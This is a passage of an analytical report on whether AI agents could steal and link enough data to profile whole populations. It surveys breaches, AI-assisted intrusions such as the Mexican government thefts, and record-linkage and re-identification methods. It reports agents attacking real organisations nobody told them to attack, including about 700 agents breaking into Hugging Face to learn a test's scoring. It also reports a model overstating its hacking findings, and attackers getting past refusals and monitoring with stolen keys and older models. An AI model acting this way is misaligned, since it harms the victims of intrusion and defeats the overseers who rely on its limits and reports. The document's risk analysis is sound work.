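Reports of breaches often count rows in a file, and one person can fill many rows. The seller of the National Public Data files advertised 2.9 billion records, which appeared in some headlines as 2.9 billion people, more than eight times the population of the United States. Atlas, a data-removal company whose analysis Krebs published in August 2024, found 272 million distinct Social Security numbers in the files, roughly one for every eleven rows. The people listed had an average age of 70, and about two million would have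 been over 120, so many must be dead.

The number of records per person is much higher for phone data. Prosecutors say the thieves took 50 billion call and text records from one phone company, believed to be AT&T, according to SC Media's *US indicts alleged Snowflake hackers*. Krebs on Security (2024) put the number of people affected at roughly 110 million, or about 450 records each.

Even the counts of people affected are uncertain. Change Healthcare told state officials that its count of 192.7 million might include duplicates because spellings of names varied, and it could not remove them all, TechTarget reported. At Equifax, many stolen records lacked identifying details, and some matched more than one known person. The company identified the people by comparing the records with its own credit databases, which the thieves had not taken.

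Establishing who was affected can also take a long time. Change reached its final figure 17 months after the attack, although it said that more than 100 data scientists were working on the files around the clock. A thief could get a rougher answer sooner, because companies have legal reasons to be thorough and the attack had damaged some of Change's files. But the thief would still have to process several terabytes of claims data to build profiles from it.

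### Whether one breach gives a profile

The OPM theft came closest to yielding near-complete profiles. According to Grand Forks Air Force Base's *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats*, the stolen files covered residence, employment, relatives, acquaintances, health, and criminal and financial history. A single agency therefore held six of the ten data classes, often in the applicant's own words. About 5.6 million records also included fingerprints, which nobody can change. But the files covered only people who had applied for a background check and 1.8 million others, mostly their partners. The application form asked about only certain kinds of health treatment and financial trouble, and it did not cover purchases, browsing or the content of messages.

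This was probably the best single theft possible for a collector interested in 100,000 federal employees, though the files were more than eleven years old by 2026. It would have been almost useless for profiling a particular person who had never needed a clearance.

A leak in Ecuador is stronger evidence that one breach could cover a country. In September 2019, researchers at vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, reported an unprotected server belonging to a local consulting firm. It held more than 20 million entries in a country of about 17 million people, so some entries were for people who had died. The entries included data from five of the ten classes, such as national identity numbers, home addresses, relatives, employers, salaries and some bank balances. Ecuador's national identity number let the firm match records from several sources, as Denmark's would. The server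 had no medical records, messages, or records of movements or browsing, however.

Separate breaches have each exposed a smaller part of ordinary Americans' data. The Equifax breach exposed names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and addresses. The Change breach exposed diagnoses, medicines and bills, but Witty testified in May 2024 that the company had found no sign of stolen doctors' charts or full medical histories. AT&T (2024) disclosed the theft of records showing the phone numbers each customer had called or texted during six months of 2022 and, for some of those contacts, the cell tower that handled them. A thief with all three datasets would have some information about a person's identity, address history, health, finances, communications and location.

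So three breaches are enough to touch most classes, but only for people who appear in all three. Equifax's theft covered 56 per cent of adults. Change's covered roughly 57 per cent of the population and AT&T's about a third. If each breach had struck people independently and at the same rate for adults and children:

share in all three ≈ 0.56 × 0.57 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10

About one adult in ten would be in all three. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because adults are more likely than children to have a phone contract and medical bills. A thief looking for one particular person would have poor odds, but one targeting a group of 100,000 would have partial files on about 10,000 members.

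Those files would also fall well short of the definition. AT&T's records had no names, content or times of day, so they do not meet the minimum for communications or location. Billing data do not show a person's income or debts. Of the six classes, perhaps only identity and, for some people, health ever met the minimum.

None of the six breaches exposed browsing histories or the content of messages. A near-complete profile can lack only one class of data, so even a thief who held all six sets could not build one. Thefts outside the table fill some of the gaps. In January 2025 hackers took records of phone movements from Gravy Analytics, a location-data broker, but the records were linked to advertising identifiers, not names.

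Messages have been much harder to steal in bulk. A 2017 US indictment accused Russian intelligence officers and their helpers of taking data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. Prosecutors said the group had used forged credentials to get into about 6,500 of those accounts, which was enough to spy on selected people but far from enough to copy everyone's mail. Since then, end-to-end encryption has prevented anyone who breaks into a provider from reading many private messages.

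### Collections that already exist

An AI system might not need to steal anything, because people have been copying, merging and trading leaked files for years. Collection #1, a bundle that surfaced in January 2019, had about 2.7 billion rows of email addresses and passwords from many earlier leaks. The security researcher Troy Hunt found 773 million distinct addresses in it. Such bundles are useful for breaking into accounts but contain few facts about the account owners.

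A Chinese dataset found in 2025 looks much more like the beginnings of a population register. Cybernews reported in June that its researchers and the security specialist Bob Diachenko had found an unprotected server with about four billion records in 16 collections. The largest had over 800 million rows, apparently identifiers from the messaging service WeChat. Others covered home addresses, bank cards, vehicles, employment, pensions and insurance. The researchers thought somebody had assembled the collections to profile Chinese citizens, but the server went offline before they could establish who owned it or check most of the contents.

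This is the best evidence that somebody has already gathered many classes of data on a large part of a country, but it is weaker evidence of finished profiles. The address collection had about 780 million rows, so even without duplicates it could cover only a little over half of China's 1.4 billion people. The whole store took up 631 gigabytes, or about 160 bytes per record, enough for little more than a name, a few numbers and an address. Nobody outside has shown that the collections were joined to one another. "Joining the records to the right person" discusses the difficulty of doing so.

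Old leaks have already helped investigators profile individuals. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat identified officers of Russia's security service who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Leaked registers of addresses and cars could not show where the men had been, so Bellingcat combined them with phone and travel records that it bought on Russia's black market. The reporters had only a handful of suspects and could check each match by hand.

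Not every stolen dataset circulates, though. No one has reported seeing the OPM or Equifax files on the open criminal market. American officials attribute both thefts to China, along with those from the health insurer Anthem and the hotel group Marriott. If they are right, the Chinese government may hold a better collection on Americans than any criminal could assemble, but anyone else would have to steal it from China or repeat the original thefts. By contrast, National Public Data's files ended up free online, and some of Change's data leaked even though the company had paid a $22 million ransom.

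The files that do circulate are often wrong. Hunt found his own email address in the National Public Data files next to personal details that were not his. Sellers have an incentive to pad their files, because buyers notice the row count before they notice duplicates. Leaks that agree with each other may all be copies of one old source, as with brokers' files.

Age is a bigger problem than error for most data classes. Almost everything in the circulating collections already exceeds the age limits for a near-complete profile when a newcomer downloads it. Birth dates, Social Security numbers, parents' names and records of chronic illnesses stay accurate much longer. A collector could use these details to recognise the same person in newer data or to pass an identity check that requires them, but would still need a fresh source for most of the profile.

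## How far AI agents can carry out such breaches

A collector would have to steal new data repeatedly to keep its profiles current. Until recently, that took a team of skilled people. Since late 2025, investigators have described a series of intrusions in which AI agents did much of the technical work. In one, in Mexico, the attacker reached the kind of government registers that a collector would need to profile a whole country.

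### The thefts from Mexican government agencies

An unknown attacker used two commercial AI systems to break into nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. Gambit found the attacker's records of the operation, including long conversations with Claude. It first said the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data*. It published a technical report in April, which SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises. The table lists the six organisations that lost the most personal data.

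| Organisation | What Gambit says the attacker took | Data classes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Identity, finances |
| Mexico City's civil registry | About 220 million civil records | Identity, family |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records | Identity, address history |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | Address history |
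| State of Jalisco | Records on 50,000 patients and 17,000 victims of domestic violence | Health |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Identity |

The stolen data included records from five of the ten data classes, though the health records covered only a tiny part of the population. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the vehicle records included each owner's taxpayer number, which would make them much easier to match with the tax files.

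The attacker typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and Claude Code turned them into 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Gambit attributes roughly 75 per cent of the commands run on the victims' systems to Claude. A model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, analysed 305 of the tax authority's servers and wrote 2,597 reports on them, which the attacker gave to Claude.

The share of commands is a poor measure of independence, because one decision to attack the tax authority matters more than a hundred commands that list files. The human attacker prepared the project in November, picked the first targets and got around the models' refusals, but Claude helped choose later targets. According to Gambit's chief strategy officer, the attacker wanted every government identity available and asked Claude where else to look. Nobody knows what the attacker did with the identities, although one tool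 built during the operation could forge tax certificates from the authority's live data.

Claude resisted at first, telling the attacker that "instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", but about 40 minutes later the attacker was running code on a government server. Claude continued to refuse some requests throughout the campaign. OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply with the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's model declined to help with the attack itself but treated the analysis of server data as routine work.

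### How much of the Mexican account holds up

Gambit sells security services and published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a strong incentive to tell a dramatic story. Several of the supposed victims also dispute its account. The tax authority reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, the electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

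These denials are weaker than they look. Monterrey's water utility, another of the nine organisations, said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025. But *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, dates the compromise to January 2026, which the statement doesn't cover. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them attack scripts written by AI. It concluded that the attacker had deeply compromised the utility's office network, then tried and failed to reach the systems that run the water supply. An organisation may also find no sign of an intrusion because its logs are poor, especially if the intruder was deleting entries.

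Dragos provides a useful second opinion, but it examined only one of the nine victims and relied on material that Gambit had recovered. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts involved and acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Its response confirms that Claude was misused, but not how much data the attacker took from the agencies.

The record counts deserve the most doubt. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, and El Cronista reported 88.6 million active taxpayers in June 2025, companies included. The claimed 195 million taxpayer records are more than twice the number of active taxpayers. They could include closed registrations, dead people and several rows for the same taxpayer, but they cannot be 195 million living people, so the "195 million identities" in Gambit's report is misleading. The claim of 220 million civil registry records is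 even stranger, because Mexico City has about nine million residents and that would be more than 20 records each. A registry keeps old births, marriages and deaths, but that many records suggests duplicates or index entries. Live Science quotes the same report as listing "295 civil records", presumably missing the word "million", but even 295 million would not match the 220 million figure.

The size of the haul also limits what it could contain. If all 150 gigabytes had been taxpayer records, each would have had

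150,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 195,000,000 records ≈ 770 bytes

or about 120 words of plain text. That is enough for a name, a tax number, an address and some figures. It isn't enough for years of tax returns, unless the attacker compressed the files or the later total was larger than the first one. But the attacker may not have needed to copy everything. SOCRadar describes a tool that fetched taxpayers' details from several of the authority's databases on demand, and such a tool would return current data for as long as the access lasted. For a collector who has to meet age limits of one to three months, that would be worth more than a single large copy.

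The evidence supports the claim that one person or a small group used AI agents to get into several government networks at once, but it does not establish that they took a complete national register.

### What other attackers took, from single targets to whole registers

Mexico is one of many cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes them as its most notable cases, not typical ones. The company had access to the attackers' sessions with Claude, but outsiders cannot check those sessions.

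The case closest to profiling chosen individuals involved a Russian espionage group. It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied whole conversations, and its victims included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. It exported mail from at least eight organisations. It also combined guest records stolen from hotel systems with data from the guests' own phones and computers to select further targets. End-to-end encryption did not protect people whose accounts the group had taken over, so an AI-assisted attacker can apparently read selected people's messages. However, the group had to work one account at a time, and Anthropic does not describe a faster method that would work for millions.

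The most relevant case of profiling a chosen group is a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included lists of party members and donors, student applications, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that showed people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine, loaded it with tens of millions of rows from these thefts and older leaks, including national health numbers, and put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. Anthropic does not say how often the search engine attached a record to the wrong person or how many kinds of data a typical entry contained, so the case is better evidence of how much one person can do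 than of near-complete profiles.

Two cases concern government registers. The Russian group also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Neither set of records seems to have covered a whole population.

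Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment-card records. They also got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The thefts that matter more to someone collecting personal data came through software companies that hold data for other businesses. One such breach gave the criminals data from roughly 200 of the company's customers, and another gave them data from thousands. These breaches come closer than most earlier thefts to the LessWrong idea of breaking into one place and getting everyone's data, though the attackers got only the data each customer kept in that one product.

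The first AI-run campaign to draw wide attention had more modest results. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. It also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Outside experts disagreed about how new the campaign was, and Anthropic published no count of personal records taken.

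Gambit's most recent large case required less human attention than its Mexican one. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026), who directs threat intelligence at Gambit, describes an operator who directed three open-source agent programs at hundreds of online shops. Sela reports that between 10 and 15 September the operator started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The thefts Gambit could confirm totalled more than 600,000 valid payment cards from two companies. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* adds that the operator typed 1,951 short prompts over 260 sessions, or seven to eight per session. The attacker in the Mexican case needed about 32 per session.

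| Operation | What people did | Personal data taken |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Chose targets, stepped in at a few important points | No count published |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Chose the first targets, typed 1,088 prompts | Tax, civil, vehicle, property and some health records |
| Russian espionage group | Made each targeting decision, revised the agents' instructions | Mailboxes, WhatsApp conversations, over 300,000 identity records |
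| Chinese-speaking group | Built the tools, reviewed results, took over some intrusions | Student data, citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Set general goals, demanded ransoms | National identifiers, millions of card records |
| French-speaking activist | Chose 42 targets, published the results | Party members and donors, political opinions, a mailbox |
| Online shops, July–September 2026 | Launched attacks, gave brief next steps | Over 600,000 payment cards |

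The shop campaign shows how cheap such attacks have become, but the $25 in the title is the average cost of a scan for weaknesses, across 101 scans. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* notes that this is not the cost of a successful breach. About one project in four led to some kind of compromise, but the operator had filtered the list of targets and favoured shops that ran their own custom-built software. A bank's customer database would be much harder to reach. A payment card number alone also adds little to a profile, because it doesn't reveal the person's income, debts or purchases.

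Gambit was also the source for an August 2026 report that Russian-speaking criminals had used an AI coding agent in attacks on seven companies. Reuters reviewed some of the data in that case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). Much of the public evidence therefore comes from Gambit and Anthropic, which both benefit when people take AI-run attacks seriously. But they offer more than bare assertions. For the shop campaign, Gambit had the operator's server with stolen data on it and checked the victims' live websites for malicious code. It treated the agents' reports of success with caution, because agents sometimes claim breaches that did not happen.

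### How often AI has acted alone

Most of these reports use *autonomous* loosely. Agents ran for hours or days without help, but a person had chosen whom to attack and would decide what to do with the proceeds. Anthropic says that in its own cases, people kept control of what mattered most to them, including choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money. It adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step, so greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm.

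In the cases Anthropic describes, agents worked most independently on narrow tasks. At one software company, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. The Russian group's scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved. Its agents also checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt any that was detected. A collector refreshing 340 million profiles every month would need this kind of unattended upkeep, but the examples so far involve a few dozen organisations at most.

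The public tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each arrangement is. By 17 November 2026, it had recorded 289 attacks since January 2023 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI.

| Role of the AI | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 | 23% |
| Assisted a human | 197 | 68% |

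The share of incidents in which AI did some of the attack work itself, alone or semi-autonomously, rose from none of the 27 in 2024 to 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026.

The site counts published reports, which by its own account "show what got noticed and written up". This could bias the share of attacks that AI ran in either direction. A company is more likely to publish an attack if AI ran it, because that makes news, while an agent that stole data quietly might never appear in any report. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list also includes many frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, in which nobody entered a computer system. Leaving these out would raise the share that AI ran alone, so 9 per cent is a poor estimate for the kind of theft a collector would need.

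Even in the 25 cases at the top of the scale, the attack ran "on its own" only after somebody had started it, and no AI system decided to steal data for its own purposes.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In a different kind of incident in 2026, AI companies' own agents attacked real organisations without being instructed to. Clubic's *Des agents IA volent 600 000 cartes de crédit* (2026) mentions such hacks, which happened during what were meant to be exercises.

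The largest such breach involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems while taking a test of hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

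These incidents are the best evidence that an agent can attack an organisation nobody told it to attack, complete the intrusion and, in the Hugging Face case, coordinate with hundreds of other agents. The scenario of an AI system acting alone requires all of that. But none of the agents was trying to build profiles of people. They attacked to further hacking tasks that people had already given them, using computing power that people had provided.

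Building profiles would also require an agent to pursue an aim for much longer. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and the victim disclosed it three days later. An agent collecting profiles would have to continue for months across many unrelated organisations, while the people running the system could inspect its activity. Anthropic's cases are somewhat less reassuring on that point, since about three months or more passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

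### Simulated networks and defended ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. These tests show what a model can do without a human partner more clearly than criminal cases do, because the testers know exactly what help the model had. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed the exercise, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

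AISI's September results concerned a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on a software supplier, although nobody had requested the attack and it was outside the limits of the exercise, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent. The increase partly reflects skill and partly how readily a model goes beyond its instructions, and the two percentages alone don't separate these effects.

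A range is in most ways easier to attack than a bank. Its designers make sure that a route to the goal exists, whereas a real network may have no usable weakness at the time of the attack. In the April exercise nobody was defending the network, so the model could set off any number of alarms without being stopped. A bank has staff who watch for unusual activity and can cut off an account or a whole office. At a large cloud provider, an attacker who gets into one customer's account also has to start again to get into the next. But a real organisation has thousands of employees who can be tricked and suppliers with weak security, which a range can only partly imitate.

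Real attacks give some idea of how agents do against stronger defences. In Monterrey, the attacker's agents got into the office network but made little progress, which SOCRadar attributes to good patching and careful password handling. Their attempt on the utility's control systems failed. In another case in Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal breached an AI supplier and then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

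The successful attacks relied mostly on familiar weaknesses. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices and exposed services, and says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. Agents may also come to exploit new weaknesses, since the Chinese-speaking group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. For now, an agent is most dangerous to organisations with poor basic security. This matters for profiling because a collector can't choose freely among victims. A card thief who fails at one shop can try another, but a collector who needs Americans' bank balances has to get into particular banks, and into many of them to cover the country.

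### Patching, detection and account bans

Defenders use the same technology. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The entries found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A company can run such a system on its own code before anybody attacks it, and a repair protects every customer who installs it.

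Installing repairs is the slow part of fixing software flaws. In June 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, cut federal agencies' deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, according to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Many of the intrusions took much less time. Anthropic describes one theft in which an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and Gambit says the agents attacking online shops usually needed less than a day. Many old systems never get the repair, and in Mexico attackers got in partly through unsupported software.

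Breaches in Mandiant's cases typically go undetected for two weeks. If an agent copies a database on the first afternoon, detection that late will not save the data, though it may still end the access that a collector needs for updates. IBM's annual survey of breached organisations in 2025 found that those using AI extensively in security detected and contained breaches about 80 days sooner on average than those that did not. IBM sells AI security products, and companies that buy such products probably have better security in other respects too, so AI may account for only part of the difference.

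Agents also make mistakes that expose them. In the campaign against online shops, an agent cleaning up after itself at a bicycle retailer deleted 180 database tables, including the owner's backups, a loss that a company would notice. A careful human thief would have left the tables alone, as would a data collector who hoped to return. The operator also left the server open enough for Gambit to recover its contents. Clubic reports that Gambit then helped take down the infrastructure and a partner firm began alerting the card companies.

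AI companies can monitor their models for misuse and so see parts of an attack that victims can't. Anthropic used monitoring to end operations against dozens of organisations, and it shared what it learned with the authorities. But the bans often came late. In Mexico, Anthropic appears to have acted after Gambit approached it, when the data had already been stolen. A ban also doesn't recover stolen files or disable tools an attacker has already built, such as the activist's search engine.

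Attackers can also work through other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen access keys, which made the activity look like that of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The operator behind the shop attacks reached models from several companies through one intermediary, and turned to an older Claude model after newer ones refused. Those refusals are an improvement in safeguards, but they don't prevent an attack if an older model that can carry it out is still available.

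A collector could avoid this monitoring by running an open model, which anyone may download, on its own computers. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) calls this "more aspirational than practical" for criminals and says that most still misuse commercial services. But open models are improving, and agents in the shop campaign did much of their work with models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Unlike a criminal, an AI system acting alone on its developer's computers could be switched off by the company monitoring it, so it would have to escape that company's notice before it could steal anything from anyone else.

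## Joining the records to the right person

A collector who has bought lists and copied databases must still decide which records in different files belong to the same person, a process called record linkage. One file might contain a Catherine Lopez in Tucson, born on 3 May 1981. Another might have a Cathy Lopez-Reed in Denver with the same birthday, and a third might list a phone with no name attached that is in a Denver suburb at night.

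A collector can make a false link, which puts a stranger's data into the profile, or miss a true one, which leaves a gap. Researchers measure false links by precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and missed links by recall, the share of true matches found. A collector who accepts only the surest matches gets high precision but low recall.

### Twenty-eight bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. The United States has about 340 million people, and halving that number 28 times leaves roughly one person, since log₂(340,000,000) ≈ 28.3. Someone's sex gives about one bit, and a full birth date gives about 15 if birthdays fall evenly over a century. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and birth date together give 29.7 bits. Since that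 is more than 28.3, these three facts, which appear in many files, should be enough to identify almost any American.

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used sex, birth date and ZIP code to find the governor of Massachusetts in medical records that carried no names. She matched the records to a voter list, which has the same three facts and a name. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a list with 54,805 voters and 365,000 possible combinations of these facts, so most voters were likely to have a combination that no one else on the list shared. The paper estimates from the 1990 census that 87 per cent of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, had a unique combination. The share falls to 53 per cent when the town replaces the ZIP code, and to 18 per cent when the county does, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

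Simple arithmetic gives almost the same result. American Scientist (2014) uses the example of a ZIP code with 5,000 residents of each sex, whose birth dates fall at random among 36,500 possible days. On average, 4,360 of each 5,000, or 87 per cent, share their birth date with nobody else of their sex. But real people crowd into large ZIP codes, and some age groups are bigger than others, so AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* describes Sweeney's 87 per cent as a maximum. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63 per cent. If that still holds, more than 120 million Americans share their ZIP code, birth date and sex with somebody else.

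### Weighing a possible match

Counting bits also assumes that the records are correct. In practice people move, marry and mistype their birthdays, so a collector needs a way to weigh agreement on some facts against disagreement on others. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, explains it with two probabilities for each field:

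- *m* is the probability that two records agree on the field if they belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of errors and changes.
- *u* is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. It measures coincidence.

When two records agree on a field, the evidence in favour of a match, in bits, is

match weight = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

When two records disagree on a field, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The table uses illustrative values for a fairly common American name.

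| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if the same | Weight if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 1 in 30,000 | +14.8 | −5.6 |
| ZIP code | 0.85 | 1 in 10,000 | +13.1 | −2.7 |

Suppose a collector compares one record from a stolen file with one record in a list of all Americans. Before the collector checks any fields, the chance that the two records belong to the same person is 1 in 340 million, so the score starts at −28.3 bits. If all four fields agree, their weights add about 42 bits and raise the score to nearly 14, which means the odds of a match are more than 12,000 to 1.

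Suppose the person has moved since the stolen file was made, so the ZIP codes differ. The other three fields still agree, but the weights add up to only about 26 bits, and the probability of a match drops to about 18 per cent. With a common name and so many people, somebody else is quite likely to share both the name and the birthday.

The same evidence makes a match much more likely in a small population. If the collector knows that both files cover only the 100,000 members of one group, the score starts at −16.6 bits, and the probability that the record of the person who moved is a match is 99.9 per cent. Someone investigating one person can also determine whether the records match by looking up the old address.

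Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, and within families they aren't. Twins usually have the same surname, birth date and ZIP code. In the example, two records that agree on these three fields but have different first names score almost 4 bits, so the formula gives a 93 per cent chance that the twins are one person. A clerk would see the problem at once, but good software can allow for it only if somebody has anticipated it.

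Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs of records into matches, non-matches and possible matches that need review. According to the review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), it minimises the number of possible matches for given rates of false matches and missed matches. The guide to an Arizona health registry, IWeb's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, describes the same three outcomes for duplicate records. If 5 per cent of Americans ended up as possible matches, somebody would have to examine 17 million cases.

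### When everyone has a number

A shared identifier can make all this unnecessary. Splink describes a perfect identifier as one with *m* = 1 and *u* = 0, meaning that each person has exactly one value and nobody else has it. Agreement on that identifier therefore has infinite weight. Denmark's and Ecuador's national ID numbers come close to this.

Matching records by an identity number only works if every file contains the number and somebody recorded it correctly. American credit, tax and benefit files usually have the Social Security number, but marketing lists leave it out. Some numbers are mistyped, and some people have used a stranger's number to get a job or a loan, which attaches the stranger's identity to their own records. Email addresses and phone numbers are weaker substitutes because people change them, which lowers *m*, and couples share them, which raises *u*.

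No national number helps with data that never had one, such as phone movements and web visits. For these the collector needs re-identification.

### Finding people in data without names

In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by hundreds of thousands of customers, with numbers in place of names. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these customers to reviews posted on the film site IMDb. A few ratings with approximate dates were enough to make a match, because hardly any two people see the same obscure films in the same weeks.

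People's movements are at least as distinctive. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes a 2013 study in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that the risk falls only slowly as the number of people grows, although critics had argued that the 2013 result might not hold in bigger datasets.

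In those 95 per cent of cases, nobody else's trace passes through the same four points, so a collector who already knows four places where a named person has been can pick out that person's trace. The figure doesn't cover a collector who starts with a trace and wants the name. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm located the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data, looked up the addresses in a free online directory, and got the right name for about 5 per cent.

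Thees and colleagues gave this second task to an AI agent. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland as targets and simulated three weeks of phone movements around each person's real home and workplace. The agent could use only public web pages and registers. It named 19 people and was right about 18, or 42 per cent of the group. A manual check had found that public sources were enough to name 25 of the 43, so the agent identified most of the people it could have. When it had too little evidence, it usually gave no name.

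One correct name turns the whole trace into a record of that person's movements. But the sample was tiny and the setting favourable. Almost half the participants lived in single-household buildings, and the agent could check building types in a Swiss federal register. In a large apartment block, a phone's position at night is not enough to identify its owner. Real traces are also noisier, although they include visits to clubs and friends that might help an investigator identify the person.

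*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. This is the most quoted figure in the field, and it is higher than any of those above. It comes from a statistical model of the population and assumes that all 15 attributes are known correctly. A collector relying on brokers' files would seldom have them all right. If each attribute were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be right for only about 21 per cent of people (0.9¹⁵).

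### The same method in a bigger crowd

Researchers usually test identification methods on hundreds or thousands of people, and a collector may need them to work on millions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to predict the difference. They start from what they call correctness, the share of people a method matches correctly. If four people in a file look identical to the method, it can do no better than guess, so each has a one in four chance. Correctness is the average of these chances:

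κ = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ 1 ÷ (size of each person's look-alike group, including that person)

As the number of people *n* grows, the groups grow and κ falls. How fast it falls depends on the amount of information, in bits, and on how unevenly people are spread over the possible combinations. The researchers estimate both from small tests. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99 per cent of people among 100 and 80 per cent among 1,000. The law then predicts only about 21 per cent among 10,000, so a small trial would overstate how well the method works on a larger population.

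Counting bits alone is misleading because correctness also depends on the second quantity, how uneven the spread is. With 40 bits of information, correctness for the world's population could be 99 per cent or 45 per cent, even though 33 bits are usually said to be enough to single out anyone on Earth.

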